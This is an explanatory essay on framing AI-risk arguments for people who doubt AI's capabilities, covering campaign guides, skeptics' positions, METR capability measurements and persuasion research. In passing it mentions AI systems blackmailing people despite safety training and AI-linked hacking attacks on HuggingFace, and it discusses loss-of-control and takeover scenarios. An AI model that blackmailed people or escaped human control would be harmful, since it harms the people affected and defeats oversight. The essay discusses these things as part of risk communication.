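# Conditional and concessive arguments about AI risk for people who doubt AI's capabilities

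## What are conditional and concessive arguments about AI risk, and whom are they for?

Conditional and concessive arguments about AI risk are ways of explaining the dangers of artificial intelligence to people who think the technology too limited to be dangerous. The danger at issue is catastrophe on a large scale and, at the extreme, existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Capability skepticism is the doubt that AI systems are, or will soon become, able enough to cause a catastrophe. A speaker can attack that doubt directly, with evidence of what AI already does. Some speakers prefer to leave it standing and to argue in a way that a doubter could accept without giving it up. A short message of this kind might run:

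> You may well be right that no AI system today could threaten humanity. Today's systems still make mistakes that a careful person would not (*admission*). But if they keep improving until they do research, planning and hacking better than any human team (*"if"*), then people may be unable to stop a system that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it (*"then"*). So developers should have to show that they can control such a system before they build it (*request*).

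A listener can accept or refuse each part separately. In the admission, the speaker grants the doubter a point. In the "if" part (the antecedent), the speaker supposes that AI reaches some level of ability, without claiming that it will. The "then" part (the consequent) describes the danger, and the speaker claims only that it would follow from that ability. The listener can agree to the request without changing their forecast. Someone who thinks superhuman hacking is a century away can still agree that its builders should first prove they can control it.

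### The four approaches

The message above begins by granting AI's limitations. This is concessive framing, which covers any argument that first admits something on the other side. Persuasion researchers call a message that mentions opposing arguments two-sided. It is refutational if it answers those arguments and non-refutational if it only mentions them. A speaker who says that AI makes foolish mistakes and then changes the subject has given a non-refutational message. Adding figures on how fast the mistakes are becoming rarer would make it refutational. The sample above fits neither type neatly, because it disputes the step from "too weak now" to "nothing to worry about" but not the claim that today's AI is too weak to threaten humanity. Speakers who make admissions hope to seem fairer and better informed, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

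A conditional argument has the form "if AI reaches a certain level, then a certain danger follows", and does not assert that AI will reach that level. Speakers often combine conditional and concessive arguments, but the two are distinct. For example, "AI cannot run a laboratory today, but it will by 2029" is concessive but not conditional, because it admits a current limit and then makes an unconditional forecast.

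Instead of asserting more, a speaker can ask what would change the listener's mind. This helps find a crux, a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the larger dispute. Suppose a listener thinks AI is harmless because it only rearranges what people have already written. If an original scientific discovery by an AI system would shake that view, then whether AI can make one is a crux for this listener. If it would not, the listener has some other reason for doubt, and the speaker can skip the examples of AI science.

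Finally, the two can agree in advance on capability milestones, which are specific, checkable things an AI system can or cannot do by a given date. They can borrow the practice of pre-registration from experimental science, writing down what they will observe and how they will interpret each outcome before they know the result. This guards against moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as evidence after the agreed evidence has arrived. Believers in AI risk can move the goalposts as easily as doubters can, for instance by finding a new reason for alarm when a predicted ability fails to appear on time.

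An if-then commitment is the policy counterpart of the request at the end of the sample message. It is a promise or rule that requires a safeguard once AI shows a stated capability. A company or legislature can adopt one while its members disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain that capability.

### What campaigners teach

Campaign groups teach some of this wording to their supporters. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, opens its short guide *How to Talk About AI Safety* with a conditional about superintelligence: "If it keeps improving, we may eventually face systems far smarter than we are". The guide mentions the danger only afterwards, as a worst case that many researchers warn of. It advises speakers to avoid hyperbole and start from real incidents, such as self-driving crashes or chatbots that gave harmful advice, then note that future systems will be far more capable,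 so the stakes will be higher. A longer companion guide, *How to discuss AI Risks*, adds deepfake frauds that tricked executives and AI systems that blackmailed people despite safety training. It describes the move from these incidents to future systems as "a small step".

For a capability skeptic, the step is larger than that. A self-driving car crashes because it drives badly, so a skeptic can take every crash as further proof that the technology is poor. The catastrophe in the sample message comes from a system that is extremely good at what it does. The blackmail example works better for the speaker because the problem there was the system's conduct, not a lack of skill.

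The Center for AI Safety also drops the conditional. Its longer guide summarizes the case in two sentences, neither with an "if": many experts believe that people "will soon create" AI far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that nobody will be able to control it. A volunteer who used both guides would leave the arrival of superintelligence open in one conversation and report it as an expert forecast in the next. Both approaches can be honest, but the forecast gives a doubter much more to object to.

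ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the existential risks of AI, relies more on forecasting. Its *Handling Common Reactions* trains speakers to defend the antecedent. If a listener objects that this sounds like science fiction, the speaker should show what AI can do now and recall experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb ruled out practical flying machines in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. If the listener is more concerned with immediate problems, the speaker should reply that the largest AI companies expect AI to match or exceed people at most tasks in perhaps two or three years. To show how fast AI is improving, the speaker adds that it could not reliably write code in 2022 and was terrible at math in 2021, but now outperforms human programmers and solves complex mathematical problems. The script also assumes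 that human-level AI will arrive, using the phrase "Once we have AI systems that can match human intelligence" where the Center for AI Safety's opening has "if".

The record in coding and mathematics is stronger evidence than historical anecdotes or appeals to company heads, because a listener can check it and the trend has continued. The anecdotes prove little because they were picked to show doubters being wrong, and anyone could compile a list of promised technologies that never came. Appeals to company heads are weakened by public distrust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published in September, found that 74 percent had "not so much" trust or "none at all" in the leaders of AI companies. A warning from such a leader may still carry weight because it seems to go against the company's interest, unlike a prediction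 that the company's product will soon match human intelligence.

The two groups differ in emphasis. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* also teaches a kind of concession. Speakers should acknowledge that skepticism is reasonable, build a "bridge" to their core message and then deliver it. In the model answer, the speaker expresses understanding for doubts about whether the risk is real, then moves straight to the alarm voiced by AI executives and developers. This concedes that the listener is reasonable but does not acknowledge anything AI cannot do. It also does not address the reason for the listener's doubt, which is one way such talk comes to sound evasive.

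All four guides cover the other two approaches only briefly. The Center for AI Safety does tell speakers to listen first and ask what the other person thinks about AI, but the purpose is to find a natural way into the subject through worries about jobs, privacy or misinformation. The listener's view of catastrophe may not depend on those worries, and none of the guides suggests agreeing on a test in advance.

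### Three kinds of doubter

The audience for these arguments is a minority, at least in the United States. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. That quarter must include some people who are unconcerned for reasons unrelated to capability, such as trust in engineers to keep powerful systems safe. In the same survey, 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Because the unconcerned and the supporters of standards add up to 111 percent, at least 11 percent of the sample must belong to both groups, which is more than two-fifths of the unconcerned. Many people will therefore agree to a request like the one in the sample message without sharing the fear behind it.

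Capability skeptics differ in which part of the message they dispute. Some think present systems are weak and see a chatbot as fancy autocomplete or a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean. *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S* (Richter, 2026) reports a survey by the data company Statista in which 28 percent of American respondents were not convinced that AI is as good as people say. This is only a rough measure of the group's size, because respondents could evidently choose several descriptions of themselves, and a person may find AI overpraised as a product and still fear where it is going. In theory, the sample message suits these skeptics best, because it grants their point about the present and asks them to consider a future they may not have thought about.

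Others have thought about that future and expect progress to stall, or at least to stop well short of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. If it is possible, Newport wrote, many key innovations are still missing, and scaling up large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, "won't be nearly enough". Newport also dismissed recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will repeatedly build better AI, as a trope that futurists have been repeating since the 1960s. Someone with these doubts can accept a conditional argument and remain unmoved, because its condition looks false to them.

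However, Newport also criticizes the AI companies. Newport says OpenAI was reckless to run the experiments that led to hacking attacks on the AI platform HuggingFace that summer, predicts more "cyber mayhem" than catastrophe, and ends the essay by advocating intervention. A campaigner who wanted only Newport's support for stricter rules would gain little by arguing about superintelligence.

A third group accepts that AI will keep improving but expects its effects on the world to come slowly. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and it rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially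 superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption by people and firms, which they expect to take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), warned readers against embracing the thesis out of disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer. A single model, weak or strong, cannot settle a thesis about how societies absorb technology. These doubters accept the premise that AI will become more capable but dispute the conclusion drawn from it, or its timing. More evidence of rapid progress, which is ControlAI's remedy, therefore does not answer their main argument.

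### Which doubts informed people still hold

By late 2026 the view that present AI systems are weak had become hard to defend. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published that November, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes doubts that survive the evidence from doubts that do not. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI; the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the ablest humans at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams leans against this perspective, a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". It is responsible because it accepts how fast AI is improving. A responsible skeptic does not call today's systems parrots or deny abilities they have. Such a skeptic also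 does not confidently announce that deep learning, the technique behind these systems, is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities rest on something mysterious that no machine could copy.

Much of the essay's opening presents evidence that makes those cruder doubts untenable. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The newer rate multiplies it by eight to sixteen in a year, compared with about three at the older rate. Williams also cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found that month with the company's model Claude. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters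 with a proven record gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July 2025. A single miss like this is weak evidence, since about one in forty-three events with those odds should happen, but it supports the same conclusion as the rest.

Some of this also bears on Newport's position. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and it cautiously attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself. That doesn't establish that recursive self-improvement will continue all the way to superintelligence, but it does make it something to measure, and calling it a "trope" is no longer an adequate reply.

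Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible skeptics, along with Narayanan. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published a day after Williams's essay, opens with a scene from the scenario "AI 2027" in which a superintelligent system exterminates humanity with biological weapons. In the subtitle, Pinker promises to separate "AI safety" from "AI doom". Informed people therefore still have doubts, and Williams says they have general grounds for them, beginning with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The perspective they doubt predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history. But Williams finds no knockdown argument among their reasons, and concludes that skeptics must allow that the other side might be right. The strongest reasons for doubt concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.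 They suggest that self-improvement will go more slowly, that superintelligence will be patchier and less powerful, and that change will be more gradual.

This finding is useful to anyone who wants to talk to skeptics, with two reservations. First, it follows partly from the definition, because Williams sets aside as irresponsible most of those who reject the direction. Newport, who doubts that superintelligence is possible, disputes more than the pace. Second, speed and scale matter. A society that has fifty years to adapt to very capable machines can notice and correct its mistakes, while one that has three may not, so a person can agree about the direction and still reasonably deny that there is an emergency.

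If Williams is right about where the live disagreement lies, some familiar concessions are out of date. Conceding that AI could not reliably write code was accurate in 2022, but at the end of 2026 it would be false, even if it pleased the listener. A speaker can still honestly grant that AI performs unevenly, that nobody knows how long the present pace will last, and that laboratories may change faster than the world around them. The "if" in the sample message also needs reconsidering because it gives no date, and much of the dispute with Narayanan, Pinker and others like them is about timing.

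## What does "if capabilities keep improving" prove?

The sample message draws on a longer argument, which has three premises and a conclusion when written out in full:

1. By year Y, AI systems will do research, planning and hacking better than any human team.
2. If they do, their effects on the world will outrun people's ability to adapt.
3. If that happens, people will lose control of at least one system that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it, and the result will be a catastrophe.
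4. So there will be a catastrophe.

A speaker who says "if capabilities keep improving" asserts only premises 2 and 3. Together they imply that if AI reaches that level, a catastrophe follows. The conclusion also requires premise 1, which the speaker has deliberately left out, so this conditional alone can't prove whether a catastrophe is coming.

The conditional may not even make a doubter think about the danger. In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. A listener who is certain that AI will never reach the level in premise 1 can therefore agree that AI at that level would end the world and, just as consistently, that it would cure every disease. The speaker learns little from such agreement, and would learn more by asking the listener to suppose that AI has reached the level and then say how likely a catastrophe would be.

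### The arithmetic

The answer to that question is a conditional probability, and it fits into a short formula:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(antecedent) × P(catastrophe, given the antecedent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener sees a 10 percent chance of AI reaching the level the argument assumes within twenty years, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be alarming for any technology, so the listener has conceded a great deal, but can still consistently hold that the overall risk is low.

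The words "by this route" matter because weaker systems might cause a catastrophe in some other way, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen, and each separate route adds to the total risk. Extra steps within a route lower its probability. If a route requires five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33 percent. A long list of routes or steps is not evidence for either side, because advocates can inflate a risk by listing routes that overlap, and skeptics can understate it by listing steps that nearly guarantee each other.

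A low probability of extinction can still be too large to ignore. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. But the conditional does not establish how much society should give up to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss.

### An "if" that can fail

"Keeps improving" is a poor antecedent because AI could keep improving without ever becoming dangerous. If AI scored 40 on a test one year, then 60, 70 and 75, closing half the remaining distance to 80 each time, it would improve every year and never reach 80. The phrase is also hard to refute, since improvement may resume after a flat year. A claim like "AI will reach level X by year Y" can be checked by a known date. It also gives the listener a definite claim to assign a probability to, because the chance of an event happening by 2030 can be very different from the chance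 of it ever happening.

The best-known candidate for X is METR's measure of task length, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, using the times skilled people took on a set of tasks. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of spring 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, and a system may finish far faster than a person would. It is also an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but that among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

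By February 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from 110 minutes roughly ten months earlier. That is one doubling in a little under four months, close to the recent trend. A speaker can turn this into an antecedent with a date, such as "by the end of 2027, some public model will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours." Reaching 160 hours from 12 takes just under four doublings. At four months each, they would be complete around May 2027. At seven months each, the average pace since 2019, they would be complete in spring 2028, after the deadline. So the claim could turn out false, and people who expect different rates of progress can disagree about it.

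Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. Cotra's median guess was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and gave a new guess of over 100 hours. Because the original forecast had numbers and a date, readers could see that it was wrong and in which direction.

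Then the measurements became less reliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so those tasks could not have shown whether a forecast of 24 hours was right. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities were still improving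 exponentially.

Independent checks suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models are well past that range, so the finding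 mainly suggests that the early part of the trend overstates progress.

The horizon may not measure anything that premise 2 needs. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a composite index of test scores, and some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own finding that AI agents do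 worse on messier tasks. Everyone could check whether a system had reached a month-long horizon on tidy software problems, but the speaker would still have to argue that such a system could outdo human teams at planning or at running a laboratory.

### Sixty years of "if"

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the conditional argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before there was any system it might apply to. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

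Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but the conditional survived because a wrong forecast of when a machine will arrive doesn't settle what it would do. This is why the form has lasted, and also why a skeptic may find it slippery. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to defend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that Good combined: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic moved Davidson strongly towards the first and only moderately towards the second. Better AI supplies more research labor, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could still slow progress.

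The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the conditional as a question to the researchers trying to improve AI's capabilities. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), ends by asking what happens if the field succeeds, and "What if we succeed?" became the starting point of his *Human Compatible* (2019). AI researchers can hardly answer that success is impossible, since they are working toward it, but someone outside the field with no stake in the project easily can.

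The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. "It" is a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. The title gives no date or probability for the "if", but Yudkowsky and Soares consider the "then" close to certain. The second factor in the formula is therefore nearly 100 percent, and the risk nearly equals the chance that somebody builds it. They want governments to reduce that chance to zero. A reader who gives the "if" a 10 percent chance and believes the title would put the risk at almost 10 percent, ten times the figure for the listener in the first example.

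### Which premise each skeptic rejects

People who think today's AI is feeble often go straight from its present failures to the belief that premise 1 is false, so a speaker who points to the trend may be raising something they haven't considered. Newport has considered it and still rejects premise 1, because he thinks key innovations are missing and may never come. Others accept that very capable AI is coming but reject premise 3, because they expect people to stay in charge of it. Pinker argued along these lines in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), on the ground that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

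Narayanan rejects premise 2. In a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan predicted that "no matter what happens inside AI companies", the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual. More invented numbers show what this does to the argument:

| Listener | AI reaches the level by year Y | Effects outrun adaptation | Control fails, with catastrophe | Risk by this route |
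|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects progress to stall | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Expects slow effects | 90% | 2% | 20% | 0.36% |
| Expects people to keep control | 90% | 50% | 1% | 0.45% |

Suppose a speaker shows all three listeners overwhelming evidence of rapid progress. The listener who expected a stall raises their probability that capabilities will keep improving from 10 to 90 percent, and their estimate of the risk rises from 1 to 9 percent. For the listener who expects slow effects, becoming certain that capabilities will keep improving raises the estimate only from 0.36 to 0.4 percent. A speaker who uses the usual framing asks this listener to suppose something they already believe, and assumes the step they dispute.

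To reach such a listener, the speaker has to argue for premise 2. Cotra tried this by separating the first effects of AI from the last. AI may well take decades to change the most cautious hospital or law firm, but a catastrophe requires fast effects in only one area. Harmful uses are a likely candidate, since regulation and customers' caution will not slow them down. Cotra also worried that companies would use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so outsiders would see little change for years and then a great deal at once. Neither point shows that effects will be fast, but both address what the listener doubts.

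### Aliens and moonshine

Narayanan also objected to the form of the argument. If advocates give up the idea that danger will grow continuously, Narayanan said, their case has the same structure as saying that "aliens might land here tomorrow without warning" and that people should therefore take costly precautions. Narayanan limited the comparison to structure. A hostile landing would be terrible, but the truth of that conditional doesn't justify heavy government spending. Advocates who want costly intervention should be able to name a continuous, real-world measure that people can track.

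This criticism is correct about the conditional alone, because nothing follows about the risk without evidence that capabilities will keep improving. It has less force once that evidence is supplied. Russell had used aliens to make the opposite point in *Human Compatible*, asking what people would do if a superior civilization sent word that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. The two comparisons differ in how much warning people get. Several companies are building AI and publishing their progress, which no company is doing with aliens.

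Existing evidence partly meets the demand for a continuous measure. Time horizons are continuous, though Narayanan could fairly call them an abstract notion of capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer, because it concerns what AI is doing inside a working company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates progress there has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The internal data from OpenAI and Google are perhaps nearest to what Narayanan asked for, and for now they support the skeptics. Naam's ratios imply that at 80 percent reliability AI could handle research tasks of around ten minutes at both companies.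 Advocates who welcome a real-world measure have to accept low results like these too.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi attacks premise 1 more directly, and in a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm called it "completely baseless" to claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. Hattiangadi argues that such claims depend on machines learning to build machines smarter than themselves, and that nobody knows what operations this would take, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. On this view, the prospect is pure speculation and there is no rational basis for concern.

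The mathematician Olle Häggström, a colleague at the same institute, replied in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that nothing in this reasoning is specific to AI, so it would rule out concern about any technology that does not exist yet. It would also undercut economists' growth forecasts, which depend largely on future inventions. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to be dismissive, and the August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons had no rational basis.

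Hand-picked anecdotes about mistaken doubters are usually weak evidence, but one is enough here because Häggström is refuting a general rule, and a single counterexample disproves it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is another counterexample. Its developers could not have listed the moves that would beat the world's best players, yet the program they had trained beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Engineers can build a system that does something they can't do or even describe themselves. But these examples rebut only the inference from "nobody knows how" to "nobody need worry". They don't establish a probability for 2030, and someone who thinks that date is too early can argue so on better grounds than Hattiangadi's.

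Reasoning about unlimited ability is another source of distrust. The argument is that an arbitrarily capable system would be dangerous and AI is growing more capable, so AI will become dangerous. A listener can accept all of this and remain calm, because it shows at most that AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability, not what that level is. Milder forms of the same dangers may appear long before AI reaches that level, and people can learn from them. The hacking attacks on HuggingFace in the summer of 2026 fit that expectation. Whether such warnings help depends on how much time separates them from the serious cases, and a listener who doesn't know where the danger level is has no more reason to assume it is far away than near.

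Arguments from the limit also make the conditional look stronger than it is. As a speaker builds more power into X, catastrophe becomes more likely given X, but X itself becomes less likely. If X is "hacks better than any human team", a listener might give X an 80 percent chance of happening and catastrophe a 5 percent chance if it does. If X is "could outwit all of humanity at once", the same listener might reverse the two figures. The chance of X leading to catastrophe is 4 percent in both cases. Getting a listener to agree that an all-powerful machine would be dangerous therefore establishes very little, because the danger is mostly built into the definition of the machine.

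### "How likely?" and "could it happen?"

All these numbers rest on the assumption that people have probabilities to give. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, which a single probability hides. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One of the three known sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence shows that the chance is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides might also have stars, so the chance is at most 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

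Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. The listener who put the risk at 1 percent could therefore mean either that catastrophe almost certainly won't happen or that almost nobody knows whether it will. In the first case, the listener is 1 percent certain of catastrophe and 99 percent certain of safety, with no ignorance. In the second, the listener might be 0.01 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.99 percent certain of safety, and 99 percent ignorant. The probability is still 1 percent in the second case because the evidence for catastrophe is still one part in a hundred of all the evidence.

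Conditional arguments mostly address whether a catastrophe could happen. The speaker describes a path to catastrophe and challenges the listener to find evidence that rules it out. Skeptics often take this as a claim about how likely catastrophe is, and object that the speaker has given no grounds for one. The speaker and the skeptic can both be right. Lohn suspects that imprecise wording accounts for some of the enormous disagreement between experts. In one study, the estimates of a "concerned" group were 250 times those of the "skeptics".

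However, anything gets a high plausibility score if nobody has evidence against it. An alien landing tomorrow might score quite high, even though there is no evidence that it will happen. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask both how strong the evidence is that a proposed risk will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For AI that outdoes human research teams, the growing time horizons and the faster progress at Anthropic are evidence that it will happen, while the ten-minute tasks and failures of judgment are evidence that it won't.

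## Does admitting what AI cannot do make a speaker more persuasive?

It can, but the gain is small and depends on whether the speaker also answers the objection that the admission raises. In experiments on other subjects, messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while those that raised it without answering it were slightly less persuasive.

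### Answering an objection and merely mentioning it

A typical experiment compares two versions of a message that argue for the same conclusion, one that leaves out opposing arguments and one that discusses them. Each participant gets one version and then reports an attitude, belief or intention. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 such comparisons, separating messages that answered opposing arguments from those that only mentioned them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes the results and similar findings on other choices a speaker makes. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) adds a figure for the amount of evidence. The last column of the table restates each correlation for an imaginary audience in which half of all listeners end up agreeing.

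| What the speaker does | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion | Listeners who agree, with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers opposing arguments | 42 | 0.08 | 54% and 46% |
| Only mentions opposing arguments | 65 | −0.05 | 47.5% and 52.5% |
| States the conclusion outright | 17 | 0.10 | 55% and 45% |
| Spells out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 | 57% and 43% |
| Gives more evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 61% and 39% |

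The first two rows come from separate sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared all three kinds of message directly. Messages that answered objections were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then messages that only mentioned objections. The order was consistent across 17 messages, so it did not depend on one topic or one well-written text.

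A likely reason is that an unanswered objection gives the listener grounds to disagree, perhaps ones they hadn't thought of. Suppose a speaker admits that AI systems make careless errors and then changes the subject. The listener may conclude that such a system could never carry out a long, complicated attack. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the plan, a 34-step plan has only about an even chance of working. This is a good argument, and the speaker supplied its main premise. The speaker could answer that a system may notice a failed step and repeat it, and that an attacker who fails against one target can try another.

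Advertising is a partial exception. O'Keefe found that advertisements which merely mentioned a drawback were more credible than one-sided ones, though no more persuasive. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising also found a gain in credibility. People expect a seller to praise the product, so an admission may pleasantly surprise them. On other topics, merely mentioning objections did not make the message more credible. An AI company's employee who admits that its product makes mistakes is roughly in the position of an advertiser. A campaigner who warns about AI has nothing to sell, so the findings on other topics probably apply better.

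### A small effect that often reverses

Even a speaker who answers every objection can't count on being more persuasive. When O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled all 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with about 20,000 participants, the average difference was almost exactly zero, as one would expect from combining 42 small gains with 65 smaller losses. Their prediction interval, the range in which the result of the next similar study should fall 95 percent of the time, ran from −0.28 to 0.27. Discussing the other side could therefore help noticeably in one setting and hurt about as much in another.

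Most advice about wording is no more dependable. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 choices, such as telling a story or asking rhetorical questions, and for 28 of them the prediction interval included both gains and losses. Giving more evidence was one of the two exceptions, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.40. Even under narrower conditions, such as a particular medium or kind of audience, 90 of 93 intervals included both gains and losses. These figures don't show that persuasion is hopeless, because they compare two versions of a message, which can both work well and differ very little.

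Finding another piece of relevant evidence is therefore usually a better use of a speaker's time than polishing an admission. The table also suggests a limit on concessions. Some speakers grant so much that their own view becomes unclear, and messages with no stated conclusion persuaded fewer people, whether the audience began in favor or opposed.

### Sounding open to the other side

Admissions may also change how the listener feels about the speaker. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognize receptive language, which shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views, then studied real disagreements. When government executives discussed contentious policies, their partners preferred the more receptive ones as teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict these preferences,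 so a speaker who feels open-minded may not sound it. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a dispute later received fewer personal attacks from their opponents.

Yeomans and colleagues turned the algorithm's findings into a "receptiveness recipe" and asked people to follow it when writing. Readers saw these writers as better future collaborators and their messages as more persuasive. However, readers can call a message persuasive without changing their minds, so their judgment is weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion.

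Northwestern University's handout on the method, *Conversational Receptiveness*, recommends acknowledging what the other person has said ("I think you're saying…") and hedging with words like "perhaps". It also suggests limiting negations and explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". The advice on explanatory words is hard to follow in a conditional argument, which relies on them, and is in tension with the finding that fuller arguments persuade better. A reasonable compromise is to use the receptive wording when responding to the listener's view, and then give the reasons in full.

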